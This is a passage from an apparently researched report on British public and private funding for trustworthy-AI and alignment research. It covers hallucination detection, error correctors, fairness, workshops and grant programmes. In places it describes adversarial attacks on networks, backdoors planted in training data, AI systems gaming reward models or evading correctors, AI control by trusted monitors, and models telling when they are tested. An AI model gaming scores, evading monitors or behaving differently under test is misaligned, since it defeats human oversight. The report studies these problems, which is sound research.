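The method worked as intended on American scans. On scans from India, which came from different patients and cameras, referring the uncertain cases made the score worse. The network's accuracy on the remaining scans hardly changed, at about 87% with no referrals and 88% with half referred, so referring the uncertain scans was little better than referring scans at random. Most of the other methods failed similarly. The top row alone would suggest that the network was better suited to India than to America.

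One method, an ensemble of networks that pool their answers, did improve on the Indian scans, from 87.0% accuracy to 93.7% when the doctor took half. However, it scored lower than the switching-off method on American scans, so nobody would have known to choose it without knowing where the networks would be used. In a different test, networks trained only on mild and moderate cases coped well with severe ones, and the switching-off method reached 100% accuracy once the doctor took about half.

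Alignment researchers also hope that an AI system will ask for help when it is unsure what people want. Band and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because the uncertainty estimates were least useful under new conditions, when people would most need them.

#### Ten answers to the same question

By 2024 Gal's group was applying the same idea to chatbots. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch answers that a model makes up. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, with another language model judging whether two answers imply each other. They then calculate the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

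entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is each meaning's share of the answers. If all ten answers are different ways of naming Paris, there is one meaning and the entropy is zero. A method that compared only the wording would find ten different answers and an entropy of 2.3. Farquhar and colleagues' own example is a question about which protein a cancer drug targets, to which a model sometimes gave the right name and sometimes one that differs by a single letter. With six answers of one kind and four of the other, the entropy would be about 0.67, which should make a user suspicious.

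They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The score is again a probability, here that a random correct answer looks more certain than a random wrong one. Grouping by meaning scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. This is a clear improvement, but the method still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round.

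The method also cannot detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Ten identical lies have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish made-up answers from cases where a model misleads people in pursuit of a reward. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic ones. (He is very probably the Seb Farquhar whose estimate of the alignment field's spending appeared earlier.)

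Even so, the subject of this work overlaps with alignment. Farquhar and colleagues present it as progress on "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and at least four other alignment works, whereas the TAS researchers' article on specification cites none. The Alan Turing Institute, which had appointed Gal, partly funded the study.

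### Tyukin's error correctors

Tyukin, who won his fellowship while at Leicester and later moved to King's College London, works on how to fix an AI system's mistakes without retraining it. Retraining is expensive and may not remove the mistake. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Mirkes and Tyukin, 2018), which predates the fellowships, describes a "corrector", a small separate program that leaves the original system unchanged.

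Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, built correctors that accept or reject a system's answers. A corrector reads the numbers inside the network, boils them down to a single score and rejects the answer if the score is too low. The engineers set the cut-off so that the corrector rejects a chosen share Δ of the mistakes they already know about. They want to know how many future mistakes it will catch. Tyukin and colleagues proved that with m known mistakes, the chance of rejecting a new one is at least

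(Δ − ε) × (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))

for any ε between 0 and 1, so the engineers can choose the ε that gives the best guarantee. The first bracket allows for the known mistakes being a slightly unlucky sample, and the second for the small chance that they are a very unlucky one. With Δ at about 92% and 288 known mistakes, the best choice of ε is near 0.1, and the corrector will catch at least 81% of new mistakes. With only 45 known mistakes and a Δ of 78%, the guarantee falls to 54%.

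The proof holds whatever the data look like, as long as new mistakes come from the same source as the old ones and the engineers designed the score without using the known mistakes.

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on broken Roman pottery. A network sorted photographs of fragments into five types of vessel and got about 42% of the 887 test pictures right. With the correctors, 69% of the accepted answers were right, but 730 of the 887 answers were rejected. The correctors rejected about 90% of the mistakes and about 70% of the correct answers. An archaeologist with plenty of time might accept that rejection rate, but it would be too high for a driverless car.

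For two of the five types, the correctors missed more mistakes on the test pictures than the guarantee allowed. In the worse case, they missed 11 out of 15, or 73%, when the limit was 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attributed this to the small sample sizes. That may be right, but if the true rate were 46%, a result that bad would occur only about 3% of the time. Because they had so few pictures, they had also used the same ones to design the score and set the cut-off, which broke one of the proof's assumptions.

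A corrector does much the same job as ARIA's planned gatekeeper, but its guarantee would not hold for a system that was trying to get past it. Such a system would make different mistakes because the corrector had learned to catch the old ones.

### Torr on attacks and Weller on fairness

Torr, also at Oxford, proposed to make neural networks harder to fool. The university gives the example of markers on a road that made a car's autopilot swerve into the opposite lane.

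A much simplified network shows why small changes can do so much damage. Suppose it scores a picture by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adding up the results. Random noise that changes every pixel by 0.01 mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken all the others, so that every change pushes the same way:

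10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The effect is a hundred times larger, and a person looking at the picture would probably notice nothing.

This matters to alignment because an AI system can also be the attacker. Engineers often train an AI system to get high scores from a second network that rates its behaviour. A system that searches hard enough for high scores may find behaviour that the second network scores too highly, which would be specification gaming. This connection is a reason to rate robustness higher than Andrew Critch did.

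Weller, at Cambridge, planned work on fairness, interpretability and robustness, with applications in criminal justice and healthcare. UKRI expected him to face trade-offs between these aims, and fairness alone involves trade-offs. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend, and that 50 out of 100 people in one group would do so, compared with 20 out of 100 in another. In both groups, the software catches 80% of those who would reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags would reoffend. However, it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, software that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three figures. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most, because engineers cannot settle that by improving the software.

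*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a paper that credits Weller's fellowship, uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which two systems, such as a human brain and a neural network, organise information in similar ways. Studying this similarity may turn out to help with teaching machines what people want, but a search for the word "alignment" would wrongly count the paper as AI alignment research.

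### Later careers

Gal moved furthest towards the alignment field. By June 2024 he was Director of Research at the government's AI Safety Institute, which ministers later renamed the AI Security Institute. The University of Oxford linked the appointment to his group's expertise in robust and reliable models.

Torr's fellowship supported work on frontier AI and its risks, though this work is not clearly alignment research. The fellowship helped to pay for *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), which began at a workshop that Meta organised. The paper also had public funding through the doctoral centre at Bath, which supported one of the other authors, and Oxford's centre for Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, which supported two. Another paper the fellowship supported, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting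 in frontier AI* (2026), examines what the most capable models can and cannot do. According to UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, Torr also contributed to a United Nations consultation on governing AI.

Wooldridge wrote papers with the Causal Incentives Working Group. Mirella Lapata set up a generative AI laboratory at Edinburgh, aiming to make the technology benefit society and the economy.

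The change in the field explains most of this better than the fellowships do. The published account of Torr's project in 2021 covers cars, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, and does not mention language models. He began working on them after ChatGPT's release, as did many researchers without fellowships. Gal's methods changed less than their applications. His group used entropy to measure uncertainty about eye scans before applying it to chatbots' answers, and he had worked on uncertainty for years before his Turing fellowship.

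The fellowships probably made such moves easier. UKRI asked the 2021 fellows for detailed costs only for the first two years and expected them to use the money flexibly, so a fellow could change topics as the field changed without applying for a new grant. The fellowships may also have influenced where people worked, which was their main purpose. Gal's may have kept him at Oxford, and so nearby when the government needed a research director for its institute, although he might well have stayed anyway.

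## Shared funders, workshops and advisers

Outside research projects, the two communities met mainly at a small yearly workshop on AI safety. A few British academics received money from private safety donors before they won public fellowships. But the two communities had few funders in common until 2025, when UKRI joined AI companies and private donors in a fund specifically for alignment research.

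### TAS and the alignment field: yearly spending

TAS cost £33.9 million and ran for about four years, from June 2020 to the middle of 2024. The average exchange rate between 2018 and 2022 was roughly $1.30 to the pound, so its yearly cost was:

£33.9m ÷ 4 = £8.5m

£8.5m × 1.30 = $11.0m

Estimates of private spending on alignment vary a great deal. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes Seb Farquhar's 2018 estimate and an upper limit that 80,000 Hours gave in 2019, which also covered work on catastrophic biological risks. A third figure is the $15.7 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended for academics and others studying alignment in deep learning systems. This was the total for one call for proposals, not an annual figure.

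| Spending | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| TAS, per year | £8.5m | $11.0m |
| Dedicated AI safety work worldwide (Farquhar) | £7.0m | $9.1m |
| AI safety and catastrophic biorisk, per year (80,000 Hours) | under £38m | under $50m |
| Open Philanthropy's call on deep learning | £12.1m | $15.7m |

On Farquhar's estimate, this British programme cost about a fifth more per year than the entire dedicated field. On the 80,000 Hours figure, it cost at least 22% as much as the field, and probably much more, since some of the $50 million was for biology. Open Philanthropy's call was worth more than a year of TAS, which suggests that private funding was catching up quickly.

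These sums are not directly comparable. Farquhar's figure covers the whole world but leaves out most researchers of the kind TAS funded, while TAS ran only in the UK. If UKRI paid its usual 80% of the full cost, the TAS work cost about £10.6 million a year.

TAS differed from alignment funding most in what the money was for. With the illustrative values used earlier for Leech's formula, a year of TAS is equivalent to about £170,000 ($220,000) of alignment research, or about 2% of Farquhar's total. TAS was therefore larger than the alignment field in funding, but tiny beside it in likely usefulness to alignment. The funding comparison is much better founded, because nobody has measured the values used in the formula, but it is less relevant.

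### The Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. Jaan Tallinn co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge centre on existential risk. In 2015 FLI awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which describes this as the first peer-reviewed grants programme for keeping AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk gave most of the money, and Open Philanthropy recommended a contribution of almost $1.2 million.

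The largest British award was $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom to set up a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on policy for AI that exceeds human abilities. Adrian Weller and Michael Wooldridge, who later became Turing AI Fellows, each received a much smaller award.

Weller received $50,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*. He proposed a one-year study of AI agents that would watch other AI agents, report unusual behaviour and perhaps set traps for the ones that misbehave. His summary mentions "potentially super-intelligent machines", so he was plainly addressing the alignment community's concern. Alignment researchers, including Buck Shlegeris, later developed a similar idea called "AI control", in which a weaker but more trusted model monitors a stronger one. Weller's public fellowship covered fairness, interpretability and robustness instead.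 Fellowships in his round averaged £1.5 million, some forty times the $50,000 he received from the Institute.

Wooldridge's $125,000 paid for work on a code of ethics for AI researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research*. He worked with the philosopher Peter Millican and with Paula Boddington, a researcher in Wooldridge's department, as the University of Oxford's *Who are we* shows. They planned to learn from medicine, where such codes are long established, and apply the lessons to medical AI, driverless vehicles and automated trading. They also planned to ask whether a code could anticipate the risks of research into superintelligence.

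By 2023 Wooldridge was openly sceptical of an AI takeover. He may already have been sceptical in 2015, since someone can see value in a code of ethics without expecting a catastrophe. His grant is a good reason not to infer researchers' beliefs from their funders.

FLI's other grants are more informative about subject. The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* include several that would have fitted easily into TAS:

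- Alex Aiken planned software that would build programs for reasoning about probabilities and prove them correct.
- Manuela Veloso wanted mobile robots to answer people's questions about why they had acted as they did.
- Peter Asaro studied who is legally liable when an autonomous system causes harm, which was also a question for the TAS grants on responsibility.
- Thomas Dietterich worked on systems that notice when they are in a situation their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask for help.

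In the same round, FLI paid Benja Fallenstein to study machines that have no incentive to resist correction, and Owain Evans to study how a machine could infer people's preferences from their choices when those people procrastinate and act on impulse. Alex Jackson worked on a closely related problem at STAI some years later.

FLI therefore treated proof, explanation and liability as part of the same effort as alignment, five years before TAS began. This supports Leech's broad view of the field, at least as a description of how one important donor saw it, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of research helped each other. Another of the grants went to Wendell Wallach at Yale for a series of workshops, because researchers on safe and controllable AI were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields".

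#### Private grants to students

There is little evidence that private donors paid students at the public doctoral centres. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to people working on risks to the distant future, offered up to $40,000 to support the career of a PhD student in technical AI safety, according to the fund's *November 2020* (2020). The grant was anonymous, so it is unclear whether the student was at a British centre.

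Francis Rhys Ward is a clearer case, because he held a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk during his UKRI-funded doctorate. But students whose fees and stipends were covered for four years had little need for private grants, and donors who wanted their money to make a difference had good reason to prefer students without such funding. The lack of shared grants may reflect these incentives more than the number of students at the centres who were interested in alignment.

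### The SafeAI and AISafety workshops

The two communities met most regularly at SafeAI and its sister workshop, AISafety. These were held at two of the field's main academic conferences, respectively the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of the two organisations in 2015, had both received FLI grants that year, so safety already had supporters among the field's leaders.

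Four of the organisers show how the committees were made up. The table covers SafeAI from 2019 to 2023 and AISafety in 2024.

| Organiser | Where they worked | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge, on existential risk | 2019–2022 |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute | 2020–2024 |
| Xiaowei Huang | Liverpool, on verifying neural networks | 2019–2024 |
| John McDermid | York, on safety engineering | 2020–2024 |

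McDermid's university led the TAS Resilience Node and one of the four projects on responsibility. Other organisers came from Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft, and CEA LIST, a French public laboratory. The organisers formed a working committee of people from both sides that lasted for years.

Both sides had reasons to take part in the workshops. *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), from CSER in Cambridge, describes them as a way to embed safety in the wider field and provide a venue for good safety research. Alignment researchers often published on their own forums, which did little for their standing in universities, and a paper at AAAI would help. *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) gives the shared aim as combining short-term and long-term perspectives "to build trustable intelligent autonomous machines", which is similar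 to the aim of the TAS programme.

#### What people presented

The 2019 SafeAI meeting in Honolulu had 22 papers. It had invited work on topics including safety standards and certification, which regulators care about, and scalable oversight, a standard alignment problem. The entry for *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* in dblp, an online bibliography, shows how the programme combined them.

Peter Eckersley gave an invited talk on value alignment, subtitled "why your AGI should not have a utility function". A utility function gives every possible outcome a single score for how good it is. Philosophers have proved that no such function for the welfare of a population can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley concluded that machines making important decisions about people should be uncertain about their objectives.

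The next session was on planning for autonomous systems. Shih-Yun Lo and two colleagues presented work on how robots can plan their movements robustly and how to test whether those movements are safe, a subject that would have suited any TAS Node. Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein looked for ways to limit the harmful side effects that can occur when planning software leaves details out of its model of the world, as it often does to save time. For example, a delivery drone that ignores unlikely gusts of wind may plan a route too close to a playground. Their paper is harder to classify as trustworthy-AI or alignment research, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had listed side effects among its main problems in 2016, but a robotics engineer would want to avoid them regardless of any concern about superintelligence.

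A team from IBM won the prize for best paper with a method for detecting backdoors. An attacker who can tamper with a network's training data may train it to behave normally until a particular signal appears, such as a sticker on a road sign. The team examined the network's internal activity on each training example and found that the tampered examples tended to form a separate group. A misaligned system that behaves well until some condition is met would pose a similar problem, but nobody would have planted the condition, so there might be no tampered examples to find.

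Two papers at the 2020 workshop came from the alignment community. Ryan Carey of the Future of Humanity Institute was an author of both, as his page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge shows. (The page dates both to the 2019 workshop, but they first appeared online in November 2019 and January 2020.)

One of Carey's papers, written with Vojta Kovařík, studies debates between two AI systems in front of a human judge who could not answer the question alone. In the simplest version they studied, a debate long enough to lay out everything reaches the truth, but cutting it by even one step can leave the judge badly wrong. Some narrower kinds of debate did much better. The other paper sets out the diagram test for incentives on which Ward, Matt MacDermott and their co-authors later built their work on intention. The test had therefore been presented to an audience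 that included safety engineers before they built on it.

#### How much the meetings achieved

Shared committee membership is stronger evidence of contact than shared vocabulary. Huang, Mallah and McDermid appear together in the organiser lists for every year from 2020 to 2024. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) lists the same eight organisers as in 2020. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left by the time of *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), but the FLI connection continued through Mallah, who is still listed as an organiser in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

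Even so, people can attend the same workshop for years without changing what they work on. The organisers seem to have expected some friction. In their opening remarks, reported in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) told participants that, with so many perspectives present, anyone could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly for missing something important, and asked for constructive discussion instead.

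Later papers co-written by people who met at the workshops would be stronger evidence of overlap. McDermid and Mallah co-wrote the workshops' introductions, but these were not research. The meetings were also small and international, and only some of their British participants had any connection to TAS. The meetings probably made each side more familiar with the other's problems, which is a modest overlap in people.

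### The £54 million package of 2023

In June 2023 ministers announced £54 million for "trustworthy and secure" AI research. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* divides it into four:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK, led from Southampton | £31m |
| AI for cutting carbon emissions | £13m |
| Two more Turing AI fellowships | £8m |
| 42 small studies in businesses | £2m |

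The £13 million went to subjects such as capturing carbon dioxide, planting woodland and breeding miscanthus, a tall grass grown for fuel. The two fellowships were for drug and food design and for medical imaging. Only Responsible AI UK and the business studies, which covered tools for assessing qualities such as fairness, privacy and security, were mainly about trustworthiness. Together they account for £33 million, 61% of the package. As with the original £179 million, the headline total overstates spending on safety.

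Responsible AI UK was close to a continuation of TAS, with a similar budget and the same lead university and director. Ministers said it would consider AI's "broader impact on wider society", but did not mention alignment or the loss of human control.

UKRI's general AI schemes also changed little. When UKRI named 20 new Turing AI Fellows in autumn 2026, it highlighted personalised medicine, clean energy and nuclear safety. Public money for alignment came through other organisations, mainly the AI Security Institute and ARIA, which was paying formal verification teams under Safeguarded AI.

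### Joint grants from UKRI and the AI Security Institute

The institute's first grants went to 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of hospitals, courts, banks and other parts of society that use AI. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel judged those on merit and likely impact. These stages resembled an ordinary UKRI competition, but the institute made the final choice.

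The institute named 48 people as leaders of the 20 projects. Comparing them with those who had held money from the earlier programmes gives a small overlap:

- **Turing AI Fellowships:** two people. Philip Torr, one of the 25 fellows appointed by 2021, is studying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer. Michael Bronstein, who won a fellowship in 2023, is working on agents that check whether information is true.
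- **Doctoral centres:** no leader is known to have been a student at one, but Richard Willis, who studied at STAI, was due to join one of the projects as a researcher.
- **TAS:** none of the people who led the Hub, a Node or a responsibility project.

These are minimum figures. TAS paid many co-investigators and gave out dozens of small grants, and some of the 48 may have received some of that money. Four of the projects have a leader at Southampton, King's College London or Nottingham, the three universities that ran the Hub, but those universities are large, so this is weak evidence of a link to TAS.

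The 20 projects overlap with TAS more in subject than in names. They include risk training for union workers, privacy and smart glasses, AI in judges' decisions, and synthetic data for driverless cars. The project closest to alignment is by Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford. Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Two good careers might be an example. A machine that gives every option a score cannot represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Eckersley made a related objection to single scores at SafeAI in 2019.

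The institute moved further from UKRI's usual method with its next scheme, the Challenge Fund. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its own researchers help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals before the final decision, whereas UKRI's peer reviewers are supposed to stay independent of applicants. The institute's approach gives applicants access to people who know the problem well, which partly answers Shlegeris's complaint about academic advisers, but it also gives a government body more influence over the research.

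### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with UKRI among its backers. The project provided direct public funding explicitly for alignment, some years after the programmes whose overlap with alignment research people had debated.

By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million and 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about four fifths of the TAS budget and averages £450,000 per project. Only part of this is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the 16 backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian governments, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a private donor to the field. UKRI's share is undisclosed, but it was now paying into the same fund as donors who had supported alignment from the start. This is the clearest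 funding overlap between the two sides.

Some recipients had also received private funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy chose Surya Ganguli at Stanford in its call on deep learning, and he now has a grant with Eva Silverstein to make the results of training easier to predict. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is also on the project's advisory board, although expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

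According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), the German recipients, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, will study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. Five researchers will work on this full time for two years. The TAS Verifiability Node had encountered the same problem in diesel cars, so British money is paying for work on much the same question in both fields, but by different people in different countries.

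The project is far more international than TAS was. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the winners are in eight. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four of the projects are in Canada. None of the three German recipients had led any part of TAS, and neither had the leaders of the projects that the institute chose as examples, who are at Yale, MIT, Stanford and LawZero. These are too few to represent all 60 winners, and the institute picked its examples to show variety. Checking every recipient against UKRI's grant records would show whether any had led part of TAS.

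None of the seven advisers came from TAS's leadership either. They include Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Shlegeris, who had argued in 2020 that alignment needs people who focus on it. On the UK AI Security Institute's website, however, Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln both support the project's search for provable guarantees, a method TAS also used. Lincoln's reason is that a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure", meaning it has to hold even when a capable system searches for ways around it. The Verifiability Node's proofs about drones did not have to meet that standard.

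It is unclear how long the funding will last. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.
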